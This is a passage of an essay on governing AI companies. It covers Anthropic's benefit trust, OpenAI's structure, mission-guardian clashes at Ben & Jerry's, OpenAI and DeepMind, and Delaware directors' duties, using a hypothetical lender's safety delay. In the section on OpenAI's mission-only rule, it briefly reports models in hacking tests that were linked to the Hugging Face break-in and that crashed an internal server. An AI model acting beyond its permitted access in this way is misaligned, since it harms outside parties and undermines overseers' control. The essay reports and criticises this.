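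Most of the founders have to agree on how to vote the Class F share before they can use their 50.1%. If they can't agree, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The other shareholders would then decide the outcome. For example, if Class A shareholders voted 60 to 40 for a candidate, the founders' share would split 60 to 40 too, and the candidate would win.

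The Class F share disappears once the number of founders at the company has stayed below three for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. The board would then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Shareholders could not replace the whole board at a single annual meeting, which would slow a hostile buyer as well as shareholders with a good reason to want new directors.

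The Class T share has no expiry date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that the trust will run it afterwards.

### Who can overrule the trust

The rules for amending the trust's powers have changed since 2023, when Morley and colleagues described three ways to do it. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also agree on a change with the directors. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow over time, but Morley and colleagues did not give its size.

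In the September 2026 charter, loops found no provision that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the listed company's founders and employees together overrule the trust. The prospectus's cover is consistent with this but does not settle it. Anthropic says there that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove most of the directors, which leaves room for exceptions, and that employees vote only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors have lost a power they could once have used without the founders, and employees now share it with the founders.

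According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with the prospectus, so the terms can at least be inspected now. Anyone who wants to copy the design should start with the override, because a trust that a simple majority of employees could help dissolve would be much weaker than one that could be dissolved only with the support of nearly all of them.

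### OpenAI's Class N shares

OpenAI also has Class N shares, but they serve the opposite purpose from Anthropic's. The OpenAI Foundation holds them, which gives it the right to appoint and remove every director of the PBC that runs the business.

On paper, this right is stronger than the LTBT's, since a single vacancy could not cost the Foundation its majority. Its weakness is that the Foundation's own board chooses the PBC's directors, rather than a separate group of trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that many members of the Foundation's board also sit on the PBC's board. If the Foundation considered replacing the PBC's directors for ignoring a risk, those members would be voting on whether to remove themselves.

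Since Christiano's appointment in September 2026, two Foundation directors, Christiano and SSC chair Kolter, have had no seat on the PBC's board, though both may attend its meetings as observers. They can judge the PBC's directors without judging themselves and can insist that the Foundation discuss a problem, but they can't outvote the directors who serve on both boards.

The Foundation's 26% stake in the PBC further complicates its position, because a profitable launch adds to what it can spend on charity. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Anthropic's trustees have no such stake and are separate from the board they help to elect. A company choosing between the two models might reasonably prefer four seats controlled by independent people to seven controlled by people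 who would be supervising themselves.

### The charge that the LTBT is powerless

Independent trustees are of little use if somebody can overrule them whenever it matters. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before Anthropic published the trust's terms, argues that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. It adds that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The post also argues that it is hard for a trust to resist people with enormous sums at stake, and that its drafters could unintentionally make it too weak to do so.

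Morley and colleagues defend the override as a failsafe for an untested arrangement. The trustees choose their own successors and answer to no voters, so if they began electing incompetent directors, somebody would need a way to stop them. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter also favour letting investors override such bodies. A threshold that rises over time is a sensible compromise, because the override becomes harder to use as the trust builds a record.

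The designers also report the founders' belief that safety and commercial success go together, but this part of their case is less convincing. Where the belief is true, ordinary directors would make the safe choice anyway, and the trust adds little. The trust matters when a safe choice costs a great deal of money, but then the people who can overrule the trust have reasons to do so.

Those people now appear to be the founders and employees. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. That stake is worth about $21 billion at the November 20 closing price of $88.91. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with more than $4 billion. Employees may be a better check, since some joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But Rijo notes that they lose their voting stock if they join a rival, so a researcher who moved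 to another laboratory over a safety dispute would have no vote on it.

Suppliers can also apply pressure without votes. The agreements Anthropic filed in October let Google tie funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Delaying a model could make those targets harder to meet. Google's purchase of shares at the listing used up part of that funding, but Zinner reports that another $10 billion remained available on conditions. Zinner rightly cautions that having such rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to influence Anthropic. Still, a trust director who favours delay may have to explain how the company would replace the money.

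The choice of trustees also affects how the trust would use its power. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Its four members in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. They are distinguished and hard to bully, but none made a career in AI safety, so they depend on others to tell them when a model is dangerous. Reserving the vacant seat for someone who has tested advanced models would reduce that dependence.

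Calling the trust "powerless" still goes too far. It can replace four of the seven directors unless the founders and employees combine against it, and four votes can decide anything that comes before the board. The directors it appoints also make up the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

But the trust is badly placed to stop a particular release. The trustees would have to learn of the danger, persuade or replace their directors, and then rely on those directors to order managers to stop. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on such decisions. Without one, managers could release a model before the trust's directors had a chance to vote on it.

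## What happened when mission guardians and investors clashed

Anthropic's trust has never clashed publicly with the company's investors, so it is unclear how well its powers would hold up. Two comparable groups have clashed publicly with investors, and both lost. One sat on the board of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, and the other on the board of OpenAI. Both were mission guardians, people whom investors did not choose but who could override investors to protect a company's stated purpose. A third body, the ethics board that Google promised when it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind, seems never to have used its power.

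### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, a consumer goods group, agreed to buy Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe the unusual board that came with the deal. It had eleven seats, and Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. The other nine directors chose their own successors. Unilever could remove one of these directors only if a majority of the nine asked it to.

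These independent directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and its brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with its essential character. Unilever kept control of finance, operations and the choice of chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately reported.

The arrangement lasted for two decades without an open fight. The directors say they objected in 2008 to a plan to close a Vermont factory, and that Unilever dropped it. Taipei Times (2024) called those years "a happy union" and reported that the brand grew to €1 billion.

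In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. The company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, sold ice cream both there and in Israel, and Israeli law barred businesses from refusing customers because of where they lived. Ben & Jerry's therefore announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence promising that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors hadn't agreed to that sentence. The website's staff worked for the chief executive, so the directors sent their objection to NBC News.

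At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by handing over the Israeli business to Zinger, including the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Zinger's licence had only six months left, but the settlement allowed Zinger to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely.

The directors sued Unilever a few days after that deal closed, and settled in December 2022. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It later promised $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. The two sides soon disagreed over these payments, and the directors sued again in November 2024. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. Jerry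 Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned that September, saying that the independence promised "in perpetuity" was gone, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Unilever moved its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) cites section 6.14 of the merger agreement, which forbids removing an independent director without a written request from a majority of the independent directors. Magnum instead introduced a nine-year limit that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 six of the board's eight members had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum accuses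 Mittal of abusive conduct and of fostering a toxic culture. Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

The former directors have had limited success in court. When the sale was announced, *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact* (Clark, 2000) reported that two directors would have power to sue Unilever at Unilever's expense. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. The judge held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, according to *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (Claims Journal, 2026). They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments.

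Five days later the company named three new independent directors. Ben Cohen, the other founder, told Wells-Spackman that the company had added them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* (Neerman, 2026) reports that the founders were still trying in October to separate the brand from Magnum.

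### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's guardians had far more power than the ice cream company's directors ever had. The board of its nonprofit controlled the subsidiary that ran the whole business. Microsoft owned 49% of that subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but it elected no directors. OpenAI had warned every investor to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

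On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. Greg Brockman, the chair, resigned in protest. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The press reported that some directors also worried about the speed of commercial releases, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch only afterwards. The directors didn't need anyone else's approval to dismiss Altman, and Microsoft learned of the decision a few minutes before the public did.

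Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. The directors refused and appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, on Sunday. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues for a new research team. By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors behind the dismissal, and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday. On Wednesday the board gave in and Altman returned. Three of the four directors agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

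No court had questioned the directors' authority. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) attributes the reversal to a powerful investor that was also a supplier and a workforce that OpenAI couldn't replace. Many employees also held equity, so they stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

During the crisis, OpenAI's strategy chief told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That may have been correct under nonprofit law. But the same researchers would then have built similar models at Microsoft, an ordinary company with no mission guardians, so the public would probably have been no safer.

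### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders tried to settle the question of control before they sold the company. When Google bought the London laboratory in January 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine from *The Economist*, that an agreement from the time of the sale gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most intellectual work) that DeepMind built. No such AI existed yet, and the board apparently had little power over the systems DeepMind was building in the meantime.

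DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Google had called off the talks. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power after the sale. Google owned all the shares, and DeepMind relied on it for money and computing power. DeepMind's parent company had also recently written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Anyone selling an AI company should therefore agree on its structure with the buyer before the sale closes, because the buyer has no need to agree to it later.

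### The case for letting investors remove guardians

Critics usually complain that mission guardians will do too little, because investors control the money. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. A mission such as benefiting humanity is so open-ended that a company can't reward guardians for achieving it, and investors can't replace guardians who get it wrong. As a result, guardians may harm investors and defeat their own purpose, which Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk".

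Fried and Reiter think that guardians' attempts to protect a company's mission backfired twice. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories, but a seller gained the right to continue there permanently. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman at least partly out of concern for safety, but he returned, most of the directors left, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati later left to start rival companies. Fried and Reiter therefore favour a "kill switch", a right for a large majority of investors to remove the guardians. Anthropic's trust was subject to a kill switch in the form they studied, though founders and employees now appear to hold the power to overrule the trust.

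The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration over a related dispute. Its account of the facts is careful, but its conclusion is stronger than several steps in the argument justify.

Fried and Reiter's sample is tiny because they count only companies that combine outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. That excludes Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies need the companies' profits for their own work, and Patagonia, which has no outside investors. It leaves Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, and only the first two have had a public clash. Fried and Reiter concede that guardians might work well at other companies, even indefinitely.

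DeepMind is understandably not among the three cases, since its ethics board apparently never overrode anybody. But it fits the older complaint that guardians do too little, and leaving out guardians who never acted makes overreach look like the usual way they fail.

The harm to Unilever's investors is also difficult to measure. Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of its value within a very short period in July 2021. The company was worth about $150 billion, so most of that figure corresponds to a single fall of up to 6% when it published disappointing results. The article they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports that the shares were down by more than a fifth after six months. By then, in January 2022, investors had just learned of Unilever's £50 billion bid for the consumer health business of GSK, a drug company.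 The shares fell by about 7% on the first trading day after that news.

The pension funds' sales, worth almost $1 billion according to Gioino, came to less than 1% of Unilever's value, and other investors bought what the funds sold. The boycott led to lawsuits and political trouble for Unilever and took up management time. But nobody has shown that it cost shareholders anything like $10 billion.

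The guardians also may not have defeated their own missions. Ben & Jerry's directors won promises of money for Palestinian causes, though they are still in court over some of it. Sutskever and Murati had both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so it seems odd to blame their later departures mainly on the people who dismissed him. OpenAI's guardians now have explicit written power to halt a release through their Safety and Security Committee. Nobody can know how safe OpenAI would be if the board had done nothing.

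The investors won both times without a kill switch, meaning a formal power to override the guardians. Unilever took eleven months and OpenAI's investors took five days. A kill switch would mainly have made winning quicker and less destructive. Even people who care about the mission would get some benefit from that, because investors who can vote guardians out have less reason to threaten to empty the company.

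But an override can also remove the protection when it matters most, since investors have the strongest reason to use it when caution is expensive. Fried and Reiter reply that a large majority of investors is unlikely to object if humanity is really at risk, and that fear of public criticism would restrain the rest. This is reassuring only if everyone agrees about the risk. In a real dispute, the evidence would probably be incomplete, and investors with billions of dollars at stake would have a reason to prefer the optimistic interpretation.

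A company that wants to let investors override its mission guardians could make the process slow. For example, it might let investors replace individual guardians but not abolish the body. The vote might take effect only after 90 days, with the disputed system switched off in the meantime. Investors could still remove incompetent guardians, but could not use the vote to rush out a particular release.

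### Preparing before using the power

Weiss (2026), a legal scholar who studies AI start-ups with structures of this kind, argues instead that outsiders chosen to protect a mission often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to founders and investors. If that is the main problem, making guardians easier to remove would weaken them further. The better lesson would be that guardians need staff support, good information and secure funding before they use a drastic power.

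OpenAI's directors had prepared very little before removing Altman. They gave employees one vague sentence of explanation. A documented account of what Altman had withheld might have persuaded some employees to wait. The interim chief executive they chose turned against them within three days. Microsoft had not promised to keep supplying money and computing power, and no other supplier was ready to replace it.

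Preparation might also have changed what the ice cream directors asked for. Their plan depended on a licensee refusing customers in one area while serving those in another, which Israeli law did not allow. A lawyer could also have warned them that Unilever might sell the Israeli business outright. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

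However, preparation takes away surprise. If OpenAI's directors had consulted fifty employees, Altman would almost certainly have heard about it and begun organising a response. Guardians who need employees' support also can't easily stop something that most employees want, especially when those employees hold shares. Preparation may therefore persuade staff to accept a three-month delay backed by test results, but few would accept the sudden removal of a popular chief executive, however good the reasons.

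The evidence is thin, but it fits this view better than it fits the case for a kill switch. Both groups of guardians had firm legal protection against removal, but they still lost because other people controlled the staff, the money or the assets. Using a power regularly in small matters may also help, because managers get used to complying and guardians find out early what information they are missing. The ice cream board's successful objection to the factory closure in 2008 is an example.

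### Warning signs

Several weaknesses were visible in these companies' documents and budgets years before anyone tested them.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can change who is eligible to serve | Magnum's nine-year limit | Do the guardians have to consent to new eligibility rules? |
| Every employee reports to someone the owner appoints | The 2021 announcement at Ben & Jerry's | Can the guardians give orders and publish statements themselves? |
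| Key staff could all move to one investor or rival | Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's employees | Who would keep the company running the next day? |
| The other side pays the bills and can stop | The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, DeepMind | Is at least a year's money already in a separate account? |
| The power begins at an undefined future event | DeepMind's ethics board | Could the guardians use it this month? |
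| The guardians may be unable to sue | The August 2026 ruling | Does the agreement name them as people who can enforce it? |

Lindley shows the first of these signs. Its charter would set qualifications for the extra director whom the investor can appoint after a breach. But the founders hold 52% of the votes and could pass a bylaw adding another qualification, such as a ban on anyone who has worked for a competing lender, which would exclude most people who have tested credit systems. The charter should specify that its list of qualifications is complete and that only holders of the investor's class of shares can approve additions.

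Lindley's testing budget has a similar weakness, because the founders' four directors could refuse to fund the amount the risk committee sets each year. A head of risk with no testers would have to keep every new system switched off, and managers could then blame the safety review for the delay. The shareholders' agreement should fix a minimum budget for three years at a time, and Lindley should pay each year's share into a separate account in advance.

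## Directors' duties when a safety control costs money

Suppose Lindley funds its testers properly, and they find a reason to hold back a lending system that would have made money. Managers will complain about the lost profit, and shareholders may ask whether directors are allowed to forgo it. Delaware law usually allows this if the directors have informed themselves, have no personal stake in the outcome and can explain how the delay serves the company.

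### An ordinary company

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders. They may consider customers, staff and the public "only instrumentally", according to case law quoted in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). A Lindley director can therefore prefer a fair lending model to a profitable one because unfair lending leads to lawsuits, fines and lost customers, but not simply because the model is fair.

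Under the business judgment rule, courts leave the decision whether to pay for a safety control to the directors. A shareholder who sues must present facts showing, for example, that most of the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in gathering information. Without such facts, the court asks only whether the decision had a rational purpose. If the shareholder proves that most of the directors had a conflict, the directors may have to show that the decision was fair to the company.

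Because the duty concerns long-term value, it usually allows directors to delay a launch for safety. The profit from launching this month is easy to count, while the possible loss is uncertain and comes later, so directors who accept a delay are choosing between two estimates. Fried and Reiter add that managers of ordinary companies can get away with giving up some profit for the public if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional.

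The rule does not protect deliberate lawbreaking. A board may not knowingly run an unlawful lending system, even if it expects the profit to exceed the fine.

### *eBay v. Newmark*

The best-known limit on public-spirited directors comes from a dispute over craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of its shares, almost the same stake as Lindley's lead investor holds. The other shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, controlled the board. After eBay started a competing business, they issued new shares that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, just below the level that could guarantee it a board seat. They also staggered the directors' elections and adopted a "poison pill", which made it impractical for eBay to sell its whole stake to one buyer.

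Newmark and Buckmaster defended the poison pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. In *eBay Domestic Holdings v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) cancelled it, holding that directors of a for-profit company cannot use a pill to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization". Chandler also found that the two men had never studied whether the culture helped the business, and that their real motive was to punish eBay. The court also cancelled the share issue but let the staggered elections stand, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

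The ruling is narrower than that quotation suggests. Courts examine poison pills closely because directors can use them to protect their own positions, so Newmark and Buckmaster had to prove that theirs was reasonable. Chandler wrote that under the business judgment rule a court would not question rational judgments about how higher pay, charitable gifts or a company's culture eventually benefit shareholders. Courts would normally apply this more lenient rule to a decision to hold back an AI system. The legal risk lies mainly in the reasons directors give. If they record that shareholders will lose money overall and that this doesn't matter, they give a plaintiff the evidence needed to win.

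### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can give such reasons openly. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected and the stated public benefit, but it sets no weights. Fried and Reiter point out that a board could give profit a weight of 20% and the other two interests 40% each.

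The first court decision on this duty was *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, in July 2026. It involved another lender, MPower Financing, a PBC that makes student loans. MPower was about to breach its debt terms when two existing investors offered a rescue. The deal let them raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85% and veto a range of corporate actions. Other shareholders sued the three directors who had approved it, and Cook, the judge in the *Masimo* case, dismissed the claim.

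Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price for shareholders, even when selling control of the company. By statute, a PBC director who balances these three interests satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), Cook read the last condition as excluding only waste, meaning a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing. The plaintiffs complained only about price, but they needed facts about all three interests to show that the directors were uninformed.

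A shareholder who could prove only that a safety delay cost a public benefit corporation (PBC) €6 million would probably lose for the same reason. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco read the ruling as giving informed and disinterested boards significant protection. But the case concerned an urgent financing, and courts have not yet applied the ruling to an AI release.

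Only shareholders can sue directors over the balance they strike, and those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if they make up less than 2%. At Anthropic's closing price on November 20, $2 million was equivalent to about 22,500 shares. OpenAI is unlisted, and 2% of it was worth about $10 billion at its own valuation in its 2025 restructuring. An applicant whom Lindley refused might sue the company for discrimination, but could not sue its directors for striking a poor balance.

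A shareholder who wins might still get no damages, because an ordinary charter clause can protect the director from paying them. The clause can apply because the statute does not treat a failure to balance interests as disloyalty or bad faith, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. The law therefore allows PBC directors to put safety first but does little to require it.

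### OpenAI's mission-only rule

Paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) takes away most of that freedom for one class of decisions. It requires the charter of OpenAI's public benefit corporation to provide that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under the charter text quoted by Fried and Reiter, directors who follow this rule do not breach their fiduciary duties and have no liability "whatsoever" for doing so.

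Paragraph 8 describes this provision as consistent with section 141(a). That seems right because the rule is in the charter. The rule also leaves the decision with the directors and changes only what they may consider.

Section 365 is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's charter, because it requires PBC directors to balance three interests and has no exception for charters that provide otherwise. OpenAI's lawyers seem to have anticipated this problem. Under the charter, directors consider only the mission "having considered the appropriate balance" of the three interests, which in effect sets the balance once, in advance, for every safety question. This is a reasonable reading of a statute that sets no weights, but the resulting balance gives profit a weight of zero, and the *Drakes Landing* decision did not address such a rule.

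The promise of no liability would not protect a director who delayed a model to help a rival they had invested in, because that director would have considered something other than the mission.

Because "safety and security" is undefined, the scope of this rule is uncertain too. But paragraph 8 covers everything the SSC's members do in that role, so the committee can probably bring a matter within the rule by acting on it. The rule does not expressly cover lobbying, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls regrettable because directors deciding whether to oppose a safety law could weigh the cost to shareholders.

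The rule forbids OpenAI's directors to consider shareholders' returns, but they can still favor commercial success because they believe it is good for humanity. OpenAI needs revenue to pay for research, and a director could sincerely believe that delaying a model would help a less careful rival. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to hurry, because it receives extra shares if the PBC's share value rises tenfold within 15 years.

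The rule also governs only directors, and many safety decisions never reach them. Not For Private Gain describes what OpenAI staff did in the weeks before the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On June 27 they linked suspicious activity to a test of the models but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. The campaign asks whether the company was following the mission-only rule, but the rule did not cover these choices if no director knew about them.

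Shareholders have little reason to sue a board for giving too much weight to profit, so enforcement depends mostly on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who would need evidence of what the directors considered. Not For Private Gain sensibly recommends that the attorneys general require each important decision by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to be recorded in writing when it is made.

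### The duty to oversee serious risks

Directors have wide freedom in how they respond to a danger, but they must make a good-faith effort to learn about it. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a board can breach it by having no system for reporting serious risks, or by having one and consciously ignoring its warnings. In either case the plaintiff must show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness. But the duty is part of the duty of loyalty, so a charter clause that shields directors from damages for carelessness doesn't cover a breach of it, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026).

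In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) allowed such a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three customers. Shareholders alleged that food-safety failures had been getting worse, but there was no record that the board had ever discussed them, Mondaq reports. Managers had decided for themselves whether to mention food safety to the directors. The court held that this was not enough for a "mission critical" risk, JD Supra recounts. Deciding who gets a loan is about as central to Lindley as food safety is to an ice cream maker, though a customer-service chatbot is probably not that central to a retailer.

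Directors sometimes fear that a safety review will create evidence against them. It can, because a plaintiff who accuses them of ignoring a warning must show they received it. Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability* describes a claim that survived partly because the board had received information about sexual misconduct.

But a warning creates legal risk mainly for directors who do nothing about it. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors over a door plug that blew out of an aircraft in flight. Shareholders pointed to "dozens of alleged red flags", according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), but the board had good reporting systems and had used its judgment about how to respond. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark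 Claims* (2026), a red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, and must relate closely to the harm that follows. An earlier suit over Boeing's safety oversight survived a motion to dismiss and ended in one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026).

Cancelling the review would therefore be a poor defence, because it would leave the directors in the same position as Blue Bell's. They would do better to read the report, ask questions and record their answer. The head of risk also has reason to pass on bad news, because Delaware courts have extended the oversight duty to officers, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026).

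Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) note in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026. They also warn that it is often hard to tell why an AI system behaves as it does, which complicates monitoring. A board can still decide what should happen when no explanation is available.

### Directors with two loyalties

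The director whom Lindley's investor named may vote on a safety delay, because the investor gains or loses from it in proportion to its shares, like every other shareholder. The public benefit corporation (PBC) statute confirms that owning shares does not by itself create a conflict when directors balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. But the director cannot vote for a delay to give the investor something to bargain with.

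The director should step aside from a decision when the investor's interests conflict with the company's. At MPower, two directors named by one of the rescuing investors stayed out of the vote on the rescue. At Lindley, the director would stay out of a vote on whether to sue the investor for withholding consent in bad faith, or on an AI system that competes with another lender the investor owns. The same applies to an executive director whose bonus depends on the number of loans.

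Someone who sits on two boards owes each company the full duty, as the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). This affects most of OpenAI's directors, who serve both the nonprofit and the PBC. As nonprofit directors they must always advance the mission, but as PBC directors they must usually balance it against other interests. Paragraph 8 removes this legal conflict on safety matters by giving both boards the same goal. The conflict still arises when, for example, the nonprofit asks the PBC for free staff.

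Paragraph 21 requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards. The PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it. The compliance chief is an odd choice because the directors are learning when to resist the PBC. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to disclose how directors handle these conflicts and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. Separate lawyers and separate meetings for the two boards would help more than annual training.

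### Binding the next board

Directors who believe in a safety control may want to stop their successors from dropping it. In *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), a board facing a hostile bid changed its poison pill so that a newly elected board could not remove it for six months if doing so would help the bidder. The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the restriction because it would have kept the new directors from using their full power on a matter of fundamental importance and was not in the charter.

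Lindley's board could not use its own resolution to ban a lending system for two years and prevent later boards from lifting the ban. It could put the ban in the charter with the shareholders' approval, or promise it to a shareholder in a contract that satisfies section 122(18). If the board imposes a delay by itself, it should set an early review date.

### A €6 million delay at Lindley

Suppose Lindley's new lending system meets every pass mark in its safety review. The testers then look at where applicants live, which no pass mark covers. Of the 5,700 past borrowers who repaid, 570 lived in a few districts with many immigrants. The system would refuse 12% of these borrowers (68) and 4% of the other 5,130 (205). Neither the testers nor the vendor can explain the gap. If the system is reacting to signs of applicants' family origins, it may be unlawful.

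The head of risk refuses approval, and the team appeals. Managers estimate that the three months needed to find the cause would cost €6 million, so the risk committee asks the full board to decide.

The directors should first question the estimate. It is only 0.7% of the group's annual revenue, but 60% of the Irish subsidiary's normal quarterly revenue. Managers may be counting loans that Lindley would still make later.

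If the figure holds up, the board needs to know what the delay would achieve. At 500 applications a week, the gap would lead the system to refuse about 30 more good borrowers from those districts in three months. Preventing those refusals would cost €200,000 per borrower, which an ordinary company could hardly justify for the borrowers' sake alone. But suppose an unlawful fault would cost Lindley €30 million in compensation, repeated assessments and lost funding, and three months' work has an 80% chance of finding and fixing it. The delay then pays for itself if the chance that the fault is unlawful is at least 25%, because 25% of 80% of €30 million is €6 million, the cost of the delay.

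A court would not expect the directors to know that chance precisely, since nobody can, but it would expect them to consider cheaper options. Lindley could launch now and have an employee check every refusal in the affected districts, perhaps 25 a week. This would help those applicants but might miss others affected by the same fault. A board could reasonably choose either course, though it would struggle to defend spending €6 million without discussing the cheaper one.

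The minutes of an ordinary company might read:

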